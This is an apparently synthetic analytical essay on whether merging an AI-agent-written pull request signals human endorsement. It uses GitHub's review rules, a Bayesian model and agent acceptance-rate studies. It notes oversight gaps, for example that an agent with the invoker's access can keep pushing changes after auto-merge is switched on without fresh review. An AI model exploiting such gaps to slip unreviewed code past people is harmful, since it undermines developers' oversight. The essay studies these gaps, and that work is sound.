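# Whether a merged AI-generated pull request signals human endorsement

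## What a merge records and what it could endorse

A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a code repository, open to review before it is merged into the shared code. AI coding agents, which take a task in ordinary language and then edit files and run commands to carry it out, now write PRs in bulk. AIDev, a public research dataset of agent-written PRs on the hosting platform GitHub, contains 930,292 of them from 116,211 repositories, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026). How far merging one of these PRs shows that a developer approves of its contents depends on what one takes the approval to cover.

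Suppose a developer at a small web shop asks an agent to add an endpoint (an address where other programs can request data) that lists a customer's orders. Her request doesn't mention the format of the order identifiers, and the agent writes code that returns them as numbers, such as 4182, rather than text, such as "4182". The tests pass and she merges the code. Five months later, a colleague asks another agent for an endpoint that lists invoices. That agent searches the repository, finds the orders endpoint, and has to decide whether the team wants numbers or just happened to merge them. The format can matter because JavaScript's ordinary number type can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so some teams send long identifiers as text. The numeric format has become a precedent, an implementation choice already in the repository that a later author may copy.

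### From task to merge

The invoker is the developer who set the agent its task. Some PRs have an invoker only in a weak sense. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes automations that start Copilot, GitHub's own agent, on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests). In these cases, a person set up the automation, but nobody assigned the individual task.

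The agent works on a branch, a parallel line of the code's history, and saves its work there as commits. Each commit is a recorded revision with its own identifier. The PR is a request to merge the branch into the shared code, and GitHub displays its diff, the lines the change would add or remove.

Automated tests then run and report their results as status checks. A repository can require certain checks, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a check also satisfies the requirement when its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so meeting the requirement doesn't prove that a test ran. By default, tests on Copilot's pull requests wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows", which approves only running the tests. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains this step as a precaution, since the workflows that run the tests may have access to secrets.

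A reviewer may next submit a formal review through the platform, which can approve the changes, request further changes or just comment. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, approving "signals that the changes are ready to merge". Reviewers can also tick each file as "Viewed", a feature GitHub introduced to help them track their own progress. The tick shows that someone clicked a box, but they may not have read the file.

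Administrators can set branch protection rules, which require a certain number of approvals, passing checks, or both before a merge. Without such rules, a person with write access can merge without review, and most agent-written PRs in the popular repositories that Russo examined have no formal review. Even where rules exist, administrators are exempt by default. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that since September 2026 administrators can also let Copilot's code reviewer submit approvals that count towards the required number, so a required approval no longer has to come from a person. This option is off by default.

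When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the state of the diff at that moment. If the author later pushes more commits, the approval lapses only if administrators have enabled dismissal of stale approvals. Otherwise it can still count, and the merged code may contain lines the approver never saw.

Someone with write access can merge a pull request immediately or turn on auto-merge, in which case GitHub merges it once the required reviews and checks pass. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* notes that a push from someone without write access cancels auto-merge, but a push from someone with write access doesn't. An agent working through the invoker's account has the invoker's access, so it can presumably keep changing the code after someone turns on auto-merge. If no rule requires a new review, GitHub will merge the changed code as soon as the tests pass.

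### What the platform stores

| Step | In the record | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Author, committer, time, content, message | Whether a person read the content |
| Opening the PR | Account, time, description | Whether the invoker read the description |
| Status check | Revision, result | Whether any test bears on a given choice |
| Formal review | Account, verdict, revision, time, any text | Which lines the reviewer read, and how closely |
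| Auto-merge | Account that switched it on, merge method | Which revision that person had looked at |
| Merge | Account, time, resulting revision | Why the change was acceptable, and to whom |

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the reference for programs that read and write reviews, requires text with "request changes" and "comment" but makes it optional with "approve". The record of an approval may therefore contain no reason for it. A program with a suitable access token can also submit a review, so the name on an approval identifies an account and not necessarily someone who read the changes.

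More is recorded about the agent's side. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how Copilot's commits link to the log of the session that produced them. If the shop had used Copilot, someone could follow the link and perhaps find out why the agent returned numbers, but the log would not contain the developer's reasons for accepting them. The nearest equivalent for human reasons is a feature GitHub announced in August (2026), which lets a person who resolves one of Copilot's review comments submit a reason for doing so. This covers only how the person handled an objection, and nobody has to explain accepting a line that drew none.

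Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of scrutiny. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state that they cannot directly observe a reviewer's intent or mental effort. They instead measure the hours from opening to closing, the share of PRs merged, and the number of comments and review events. They say a long wait may reflect careful inspection or hesitation, but it may also reflect a weekend when nobody was working. Russo avoids calling the same interval "decision" time because bots sometimes merge or close PRs, and the records don't distinguish those cases.

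### Whose name is on the pull request

According to Russo's paper, Copilot and Devin, an agent that people can start from a chat or web interface, act through their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs through the account of the person who launched them, so a PR's listed author can be either a bot or that person. If the shop's developer had used Copilot, the record would show a bot opening the PR and a person merging it, which looks like one party checking another's work. If she had used Claude Code and behaved the same way, the record would show a self-merge, meaning that the same account opened and merged the PR. Differences in self-merge rates between agents therefore partly reflect which accounts the products use.

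In most of AIDev's curated subset of 33,596 PRs from more popular repositories, the account listed as the opener belongs to a person even though an agent wrote the code. Siddiq and colleagues' counts for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, whose PRs are opened this way, add up to 23,799, or about 71% of the subset. Devin's PRs present the opposite difficulty, because 81% of them had no identifiable invoker in the repositories where Russo looked for one.

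GitHub's approval rules partly make up for the difference. Authors cannot approve their own PRs, according to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, so a Claude Code user cannot approve a PR she prompted. This rule wouldn't stop a Copilot user, because the bot is the author, so GitHub has a separate rule that the user's approval of a Copilot PR she requested doesn't count towards the required number. Microsoft's training page *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* gives the purpose as an independent review before the merge. Both rules restrict only approval, so either user can merge alone if the repository requires no approval.

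Commits also name authors. Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the invoker as co-author. Claude Code, run on a developer's own machine, uses the name and email address in her settings for Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, so its commits list her as the author. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) points out that Git is designed to work this way. Claude Code may appear as co-author, but a setting removes that line, as a blog post by VelvetShark shows. Since June 2026, a search on GitHub's website for a person's PRs also returns those that Copilot opened at that person's direction, and a new dashboard lists the author as "username with Copilot", according to *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (GitHub, 2026). This assigns responsibility for the PR to that person, who may never have looked at the code.

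### Entry, behaviour and implementation choices

Endorsement is a person's approval of something they considered, and a person could endorse at least three things about a merged PR. The first is its entry, meaning that the change may go into the shared code now. The second is its behaviour, for example that a program asking for a customer's orders gets those orders and nobody else's. The third is an implementation choice, which is one of several ways to write the code that all meet the stated requirement, such as using numbers instead of text, or a new helper function instead of an existing one. GitHub defines an approving review as approval of merging the proposed changes, which covers only entry.

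Whether something counts as behaviour or as an implementation choice depends on the request. The developer asked for a list of orders, and she would get one whether the endpoint returned 4182 as a number or as text, so the format was an implementation choice. It is also behaviour in one sense, because any program that calls the endpoint can tell the two formats apart. If she had asked for text, returning numbers would have been a fault.

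A reviewer may merge a PR even if they dislike some of the choices in it. GitHub merges a PR whole, and a few hundred lines can easily contain dozens of choices. A reviewer who would have preferred text to numbers, for example, may approve the PR anyway because the shop needs the endpoint today and the choice isn't worth another round of review. A maintainer can also like how a change is written and still reject it because the feature doesn't belong in the project.

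### What the approval rested on

The basis for the person's decision to merge is a separate matter. They may have read the code, run it, relied on the tests, or trusted the agent's report of its own work.

Reading can support endorsement of all three things, but only for the parts the reader noticed. Someone who runs the orders endpoint learns how it behaves on the inputs they tried. They probably also see the numbers on the screen without considering that the identifiers could have had another format.

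Tests support claims about the behaviour they exercise, but a test the agent wrote can protect a choice that no person made. Suppose one of the agent's tests compares the identifier with the number 4182. It passes because the code returns numbers, and it will fail if a colleague later switches the identifier to text.

Trusting the agent's report is usually the weakest basis for endorsing what the code does, since the agent may be wrong about that. For an implementation choice, though, the report can be a better basis than reading the code. If the PR description includes the line "identifiers are numbers, as in the database", and the developer reads that line and agrees, she has endorsed the choice without opening a file. A colleague who scrolls through the entire diff may miss it. The report also need not come from the agent that wrote the code. GitHub's guide for reviewers suggests asking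 Copilot Chat what problem a PR solves, so an approval can rest on one AI system's summary of another's work.

The record does not reliably show any of these bases. A silent merge, one with no recorded review or discussion, may follow a careful reading, because an invoker who works with an agent in her own editor can read every line before the PR exists. A reviewer may also formally approve a PR without any examination that could have led to refusal.

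### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

A person's endorsement of a choice is actual if they considered the choice and approved it, and hypothetical if they would approve it when asked. Suppose the shop's developer never noticed that the identifiers were numbers. Her merge would look the same whether, if asked, she would say that numbers are right because the database uses them, that the identifiers should be text because they will soon be too long for JavaScript, or that she doesn't care.

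Neither kind of endorsement implies the other. A person can consider numbers and approve them because she has forgotten about the long identifiers, and so actually endorse something she would reject with the facts in front of her. People would also readily approve plenty of code that nobody has ever thought about.

Hypothetical endorsement is also less definite than actual endorsement, because it depends on whom one asks, when, and with what information. The developer might have accepted numeric identifiers on the day of the merge but reject them five months later. She is also only one member of the team, and the colleague who looks after the mobile app may have firm views on identifiers but not know that the endpoint exists.

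Hypothetical endorsement would be enough for the agent writing the invoices endpoint. It needs to know which format the team would choose today, and it makes little difference whether anyone deliberated over the orders endpoint. But nobody asked which format the team preferred at the merge, so the repository doesn't contain the answer. The agent has to infer it from the fact that the numbers were merged, or ask a person.

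## How much a merge should change a belief about approval

Whoever writes the shop's invoices endpoint, a colleague or an agent, could guess whether the developer would approve of numeric identifiers without knowing that she merged them. The merge is a reason to revise that guess, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Let E be "the responsible person would approve this implementation choice" and M be "someone merged it". In its odds form the rule is:

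posterior odds of E = prior odds of E × P(M given E) / P(M given not E)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how often a choice is merged when the responsible person would approve it, divided by how often it is merged when she wouldn't.

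If nobody looks at the identifiers, a format she would dislike is as likely to be merged as one she would like. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the merge is no evidence about whether she approves of the format. It may still be good evidence that she wanted an orders endpoint.

### A model of the likelihood ratio

Suppose that, among PRs otherwise ready to merge, someone examines the choice in question in a share r of cases. Anyone who examines an unwanted choice stops it with probability d, either by refusing the PR or by having the choice changed before the merge. An unwanted choice then gets through with probability P(M given not E) = 1 − rd. If wanted choices always get through, P(M given E) = 1, and the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − rd).

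PRs also fail for unrelated reasons, such as a broken test. If these are equally common for wanted and unwanted choices, they reduce both merge probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But reviewers who sometimes send back choices the responsible person would have approved move the ratio back towards 1.

With a prior of 0.70, r = 0.2 and d = 0.5 give a ratio of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a posterior of about 0.72. Raising r to 0.9 and d to 0.8 gives a ratio of 1/0.28, or 3.57, and a posterior of about 0.89. All these inputs are invented, and the table shows only how the formula behaves.

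| r | d | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from 0.50 | Posterior from 0.70 | Posterior from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.57 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When r is 0.2, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if the reviewer rejects every unwanted choice they consider. Each choice in a PR has its own r. If a reviewer opens every PR but considers only six of the forty choices in each, the average r is 0.15.

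### A high posterior may come from the prior

An unexamined choice with a prior of 0.90 stays at 0.90 after the merge, slightly above where a carefully examined choice that started at 0.70 ends up. The high prior might be reasonable, for instance because the shop's database already stores the identifiers as numbers. But it would be just as high if the PR were still open, so the merge did not raise it.

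A merge rate doesn't show how much of what a team merges is wanted and how much is unwanted but got past review. For example, a careful team and a careless team could each merge 90% of the implementation choices that agents propose. If the careful team wants 90% of the proposed choices and stops all the others, it wants everything it merges. If the careless team wants only 20% and stops one in eight of the others, it wants about 22% of what it merges.

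This is a small case of a known problem in inferring preferences from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) points out that economists' method of revealed preference assumes people behave rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation alone can't reveal both how rational people are and what they prefer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) summarises this result with the proviso "unless one makes normative assumptions". In the merge model, the product rd plays the role of the rationality assumption. Someone who treats every merge as strong endorsement has, usually without saying so, assumed a high rd.

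### The case for reading a merge as endorsement

There are good reasons to assume a high rd. People do refuse agent-written PRs. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 9,799 closed ones that they classed as human-reviewed and found that 3,620 (37%) had closed without a merge. Reviewers also intervened in some of the PRs that were merged. In a sample of 364 merged PRs, the agent revised its code after reviewer feedback in 28, and reviewers added their own commits in another 28. These interventions often concerned missing tests or the repository's conventions. One could argue that a team that corrects breaches of convention before merging has accepted the choices it left unchanged.

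Whoever merges a pull request also accepts responsibility for the result, which gives them a reason to look at the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they valued clear statements of who owns an AI-written change and were more likely to withhold approval when they remained uncertain. If they behave as they report, a merge means that someone's doubts about the change were settled.

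An experienced developer may comment only when something is wrong, so merging without comment doesn't mean the developer was inattentive. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) covers agent-written changes to build files, the scripts that turn source code into a running program. Developers merged 238 of 387 such pull requests, mostly right after the automated checks had passed and without modifying the code. They could have read the code while the checks were running, and some of them praised the agent.

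Human-written code is also often merged without a second person's approval. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account opened and merged 57.63% of merged human PRs, compared with 77.51% of merged agent-written ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 61% of human PRs that nobody else had approved were still merged, 88% of them by their own author. In the data company Airbyte's repository, someone other than the author approved only 17 of 162 human PRs, but 152 were merged. Few people would say that Airbyte's developers don't endorse Airbyte's code, so it seems arbitrary to require more evidence of endorsement for a PR because an agent wrote it.

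*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) also offers a more general argument, developed for robots. A place where people have been living and working is already arranged largely as they want it. If a household robot finds an intact vase in the middle of a room that its owner crosses every day, it can infer that the owner cares about not breaking it, even if nobody has said so. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats such a state as an implicit choice and gives the example of a clean carpet that people must have been walking around. By the same reasoning, a repository that a team has worked in for years should contain a lot of information about how the team likes its code.

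### Refusal and the options a person noticed

Reviewers' ability to refuse a PR makes d greater than zero only for choices that they refuse PRs over. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected PRs and traced 35.7% to technical failures and 31.2% to workflow, such as duplicates or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Reviewers may have rejected some of these because they objected to how the agent wrote the code, but a rejection rate of 37% doesn't mean that reviewers stop 37% of the implementation choices they dislike. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a case in the crewAI repository where the same deletion was merged under a human author but stalled at approval under a bot account, so a judgement of the code can't explain the difference.

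A reviewer can also refuse only what she has noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never saw the cheaper packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. Their paper uses a standard model of a person who usually, but not always, picks the better option:

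P(choice c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options considered

Here β measures how reliably the person picks what she values more. If the developer considered only numbers as a format, the sum has a single term and the fraction is 1 whatever she would have preferred, which is the model's r = 0 case. If she also considers text, the fraction depends on her preferences, so her choice is evidence about them.

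Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considered only routes ending at a marked goal, and so chose a long one through lava. A robot that assumed she had rejected a lava-free route ending elsewhere was badly wrong about what she valued. But when the researchers randomly varied which options the person considered, the median loss from wrong assumptions about those options was zero, because the robot usually chose the same behaviour anyway.

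Shah and colleagues' method has a matching limitation. When the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, the algorithm inferred almost no preference about it, since leaving it intact took her no effort. Likewise, if nobody had a reason to look at the shop's identifiers, we should infer almost no preference about them. Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm knowledge of how the simulated environment works, because without it, it is hard to tell whether people created a given feature. That is a real difficulty in a repository full of agent-written code.

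As the vase example suggests, survival adds evidence, but only when someone had a chance to object. If the merge and nine later edits to the endpoint each gave someone an independent chance to object, with r = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the ratios would multiply to 2.87 and raise the probability of approval from the prior of 0.70 to 0.87. Real chances are rarely independent, because the same developer tends to overlook the same thing twice. Five months in which nobody opened the file add no evidence, and neither does another copy of the numeric format, unless someone examined the choice when that copy was added.

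So knowing that a reviewer could refuse tells us little until we know r for the particular choice. d matters too, and some review norms are designed to keep it low. Under Google's reviewer guide, in the copy hosted by Slab, reviewers should accept the author's preference when the author can show that several approaches are equally valid. If a reviewer follows this norm, her merge is fair evidence that she finds numbers tolerable but poor evidence that she wants the invoices endpoint to use them too.

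### Responsibility and silent reading under load

People can accept responsibility for something without examining it. A newspaper's publisher, for example, answers for every article but reads few of them. Responsibility raises r only if it makes people examine the choice, which probably depends on who suffers if the choice turns out badly. A developer who expects a broken endpoint to wake her at night will test it. She may not check whether identifiers will grow too long for JavaScript, because that would first affect the colleague who maintains the mobile app, perhaps a year later.

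*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) makes this link explicit in a theory of review built from blog posts and Reddit threads. The theory separates review depth, which is close to r, from review effectiveness, which is close to d. It proposes that accountability makes review deeper, while a heavy workload or polished-looking code makes it shallower. Lost intent, meaning that no person formed the reasons behind the code, makes review less effective even when the reviewer tries hard, because she has nothing to check the code against. These claims come from practitioners, and the paper presents them as hypotheses to test. To settle the argument from responsibility, one would compare r between teams that hold the person who merges accountable and similar teams that don't.

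Silent reading is directly a claim about r, and the main reason to doubt it is the load on reviewers. Agents produce changes with little human effort, while the hours available for reading them stay roughly the same. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs in AIDev. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The reviewers who became more approving also tended to be the ones who cut back their comments most.

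Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that people whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. That inference is shaky because an equally attentive reviewer would find less to comment on if agents' code improved, and the paper has no direct measure of code quality over time. Another reason for doubt is that Agarwal and colleagues found recorded human review of agent-written PRs becoming more common through early 2026. In the model, better code raises the prior, while habituation lowers r. Both produce more approvals, but only habituation makes each approval weaker evidence. Researchers could measure rd without interpreting comments by planting unwanted choices in PRs and counting how many the same reviewers stop, early and late.

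### Why quiet human merges are different

When a developer's own code is merged with little discussion, the evidence that she approved it comes mostly from her having written it. The merge was probably never why people treated such code as endorsed. A developer who types the orders endpoint herself has to write either a number or a string. She may do it from habit, but she has at least handled the choice, and when she merges her own PR, she is both its author and the person responsible for it. This weakens what looks like the best argument for treating merged AI-generated PRs as endorsed, which is that human-written PRs are also merged with little discussion. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) even found recorded human participation in nearly equal shares of agent-written and human-written PRs from the same repositories.

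When an agent writes the endpoint, that evidence disappears unless the invoker supplied the choice or examined it. Agarwal and colleagues note that independent review is more common for agent-written PRs than for human-written ones if the invoker counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, and less common if she counts as an author reviewing her own. The likelihood ratio is the same under either label. If she asked for numeric identifiers in her prompt, her approval of them is about as well founded as if she had typed the code. If she never thought about the format, the record still looks like that of a maintainer merging his own work, but the merge is not evidence that she approved of the format.

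Human authorship shouldn't count too heavily as evidence of approval either, because developers paste code they haven't thought about, and an author's taste may differ from the team's. The comparison with agent merges depends on what share of implementation choices the responsible person considered before the merge, whether while writing the code, prompting the agent or reading the diff. If people who invoke agents considered nearly as many choices as human authors do, quiet agent merges would deserve nearly the same trust.

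## Acceptance rates of agent-written pull requests

Researchers have often studied how developers treat agent-written PRs by counting merges, which is the easiest method. An acceptance rate doesn't show which implementation choices anyone considered, but it limits how much we can infer from a single merge. If a repository's maintainers merge nearly everything, a merge there is weak evidence of approval.

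### The AIDev dataset

Most public figures on acceptance rates come from the AIDev dataset. Siddiq and colleagues count 932,791 PRs in 116,211 repositories, slightly more PRs than Russo counts in the same repositories. AIDev identifies an agent's work from the bot account that opened the PR, labels that agent platforms add, or commit metadata. A PR written with an agent that left none of these traces is missing from the dataset, and a study may count it as human-written.

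Most studies use the curated subset of 33,596 PRs, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity). The PRs date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, and a large share of them come from a few sources. Codex wrote 21,799, although OpenAI released it only on 16 May 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) uses a pool of 19,403 PRs filtered from AIDev, of which 39.3% (about 7,600) came from one repository, the programming-language project mochilang/mochi.

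The agents in the subset are also out of date. He, Agarwal and colleagues note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that practitioners regarded Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as a step change in agentic coding. Anthropic released those models in November 2025 and February 2026, after the subset ends.

AIDev's fourth version contains 2.7 million PRs up to 24 October 2025, including 71,677 from repositories with more than 100 stars. *Merged, Not Measured* selected the performance fixes among them, which are changes meant to make a program faster or less wasteful. Maintainers merged 57% of the 1,105 that had closed, and from May 2025 the monthly merge rate stayed between 53% and 69%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) collected PRs up to the end of September 2026 but studied what review comments refer to, not acceptance.

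### How the filter changes the rate

Three studies of the same curated subset report acceptance rates of 43%, 45% and 68% for Copilot. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gets 43% by dividing the 2,139 merged Copilot PRs by all 4,970. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, get 45% by calculating a rate for each of ten task types and averaging the ten, so 15 style changes count as much as 1,993 bug fixes.

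Both calculations count a PR that is still open as not accepted. According to Russo, the last closing event in the data came less than four hours after the last PR was opened. A PR opened in the final days of July therefore lowers the agent's acceptance rate if the maintainers took a week to decide.

The 68% comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The study included only closed PRs from repositories with either of two permissive licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. The table compares its rates with those for the whole subset and for the later performance fixes.

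| Agent | Whole curated subset | Pinna and colleagues' filter | Closed performance fixes, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% of 21,799 | 77.9% of 2,002 | 73% of 408 |
| Cursor | 65.2% of 1,541 | 74.5% of 569 | 42% of 89 |
| Claude Code | 59.0% of 459 | 71.9% of 139 | 73% of 51 |
| Devin | 53.8% of 4,827 | 61.6% of 2,252 | 30% of 145 |
| Copilot | 43.0% of 4,970 | 68.0% of 2,194 | 50% of 397 |

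The filter raises Copilot's acceptance rate and lowers Codex's because it removes mostly unmerged PRs from Copilot's total and mostly merged ones from Codex's. The published rates imply that developers had merged about 23% of the 2,776 Copilot PRs it removes and about 83% of the 19,797 Codex PRs. Copilot PRs also meet the requirement for a comment from someone other than the creator more easily. A bot opens them, so a comment from the user who invoked Copilot counts, whereas a Codex user is the creator of the PR she prompted, so her own comment does not.

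Leaving out open PRs makes sense for judging what a merge signals, because nobody has refused them yet. But leaving out PRs without comments also removes the merges made without comment, whose meaning is the most doubtful. The 68% therefore describes PRs that drew some recorded attention, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the rest.

Acceptance rates vary between samples. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that developers accepted 83.8% of an earlier set of Claude Code PRs, compared with 59% in AIDev's subset. In Peralta and colleagues' initial sample of closed PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars, maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61%. For bug fixes, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a rejection rate of 46.41%, while the counts from Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran imply that developers merged about 65% of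 all fixes in AIDev's subset.

### Agents and tasks

Acceptance also varies with the kind of work. The rates below are from Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran and include open PRs. The number of PRs is in brackets.

| Task | Codex | Copilot | Devin | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 81% (10,019) | 38% (1,661) | 54% (1,904) | 60% (616) | 57% (250) |
| Bug fix | 82% (4,338) | 42% (1,993) | 43% (1,249) | 68% (411) | 57% (115) |
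| Documentation | 92% (2,570) | 61% (458) | 71% (620) | 74% (207) | 75% (32) |
| Tests | 84% (2,029) | 37% (167) | 50% (117) | 62% (37) | 50% (6) |
| Refactoring | 80% (1,413) | 48% (301) | 57% (437) | 65% (111) | 50% (26) |
| Routine chores | 84% (425) | 44% (126) | 57% (281) | 74% (50) | 71% (14) |
| Build files | 87% (392) | 50% (121) | 58% (64) | 57% (42) | 88% (8) |
| Performance | 68% (207) | 27% (44) | 35% (62) | 46% (24) | 67% (3) |

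Every agent has its documentation pull requests accepted more often than its new features. Pinna and colleagues found the same pattern under their filter, with acceptance rates of 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for new features. They suggest that agents may be better at well-structured tasks or that reviewers may hold documentation to a lower standard. It isn't possible to tell which from the acceptance rate, but only a lower standard would make each merge weaker evidence of approval.

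Codex's lead over Copilot appears in every row, so the mix of tasks can't explain it. *Merged, Not Measured* attributes most of the ranking among agents to whose account opens the PR, since people who launch Codex usually merge its work themselves, while someone other than the bot has to merge Copilot's. Part of the apparent difference in code quality is probably due to who decides whether to merge.

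### The receiving repository

In the study of performance fixes, the best predictor of a merge was the share of earlier agent PRs that the repository had merged. Maintainers merged 33% of the 165 fixes in repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of their decided agent PRs, 57% of the 521 fixes in a middle band, and 84% of the 255 fixes in repositories that had merged more than about 90%. In a regression that also accounted for the agent and the content of the fix, each additional ten percentage points in the earlier merge rate multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.30.

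Two Copilot fixes show the pattern. Their descriptions had the same layout and nearly the same length (477 and 480 words), and neither drew a comment. One went to jirihofman/portfolio, which had merged seven of its eight other closed agent PRs, and the owner merged it after 18 minutes. The other went to bryanedds/Nu, which had merged two of its 14 other closed agent PRs, and it was closed unmerged after a week.

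Repositories differ more in their tendency to reject agent-written PRs than human-written ones. Russo compared both kinds within the same 280 repositories and estimated that the variance between repositories in this tendency was 2.39 times as large for agent-written PRs (95% interval 1.71 to 3.47). Some of that difference may reflect the work agents receive in different repositories, because the size of agent-written PRs also varied more between repositories, and authors determine size before review begins.

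The repository's merge rate puts a ceiling on what a merge can show. Suppose the responsible person would approve a share p of the implementation choices agents propose, and a share m of all the proposed choices enters the code. With E for her approval and M for the merge, as before, Bayes' rule gives:

P(E given M) = p × P(M given E) / m

The probability that an approved PR is merged can't exceed 1, so the probability of approval after a merge can't exceed p/m, where p is the probability of approval before the merge is known and m is the merge rate. In repositories that merged more than 91% of their other agent PRs, maintainers accepted 96% of Codex's performance fixes. If m is 0.96 and p is 0.70, a merge can raise the probability of approval to at most 0.73, however carefully anyone read the code. If m is 0.57 instead, p/m is greater than 1 and sets no limit.

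Acceptance rates count whole PRs, while m counts choices, so the two can differ. If a reviewer has the shop's identifiers changed to text before merging, the PR counts as accepted even though she refused the numeric format. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* looked for such changes by counting merged PRs with a single commit, and found that most agent-written PRs and most human PRs were not revised later. Developers can also reject work before it becomes a PR. A developer who discards three attempts in her editor, then opens a PR with the fourth and sees it merged, has an acceptance rate of 100%. She was still selective, but the evidence for that is her decision to open the PR.

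A low merge rate doesn't guarantee that merges are informative either, because maintainers may refuse for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 61% of the 480 rejected fixes had no stated reason. Merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed, which suggests that maintainers preferred replacing code to adding it. This difference was strong in repositories with middling merge rates, but the researchers couldn't detect it in those where maintainers rarely merged agents' work. A merge is probably most informative about the code where maintainers decide case by case.

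There is some evidence that the code affects whether a pull request is merged. The researchers gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and hid the outcomes. In 33 pairs, the model chose the merged fix as the one it would merge, often because the rejected one added more complexity. Merges in these repositories therefore carry information about features that a careful reader can see. It is unknown whether the maintainers read the code that carefully, and a preference for less complexity does not show that they had an opinion on details such as the format of an identifier.

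### Merge rates by type of reviewer

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) grouped agent-written PRs by who had commented on specific lines. Of the 281 PRs with comments only from review agents (AI tools that comment on proposed code), 127 (45.2%) were merged, compared with 804 of the 1,176 (68.4%) with comments only from people. PRs with comments from both were merged at rates between 61% and 68%.

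The comparison can't show that a human reviewer makes a merge more likely, because nobody assigned reviewers at random. A maintainer's lack of interest in a change may explain both why the PR received only automatic comments and why it wasn't merged. Projects that use review agents may also differ from those that don't in size, in the coding agents they use and in how they treat agents' work. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that correlation doesn't imply causation.

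The sample also excludes every PR with a formal approval or a request for changes, because review agents had made neither kind of decision on their own. Human reviewers were most explicit in those cases. Open PRs count as unmerged here too, and the rates without them are 56% and 76%.

The paper suggests that noisy comments are one reason for the low acceptance rate. In 59 of the 98 unmerged PRs reviewed only by agents, at most 30% of the comments raised a substantive problem. The paper doesn't give a similar figure for the 127 that were merged. If the comments on those were just as noisy, noise can't explain why the other 98 weren't merged.

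### Reverts after the merge

People sometimes merge a change and later learn that they didn't want it. *Merged, Not Measured* rebuilt and measured 30 merged performance fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine showed no significant gain or slowed the code down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. The sample included only fixes that could be run in isolation, so these shares may not hold for other fixes.

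In another merged fix, Codex added a cache to wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, so that zooming wouldn't repeat the calculation. The code never sets the field it uses to recognise a recording it has already processed, so it still repeats the calculation every time. The owner merged the PR four minutes after opening it. The waveform presumably still appears, so users have little reason to complain and the owner has little reason to undo the merge.

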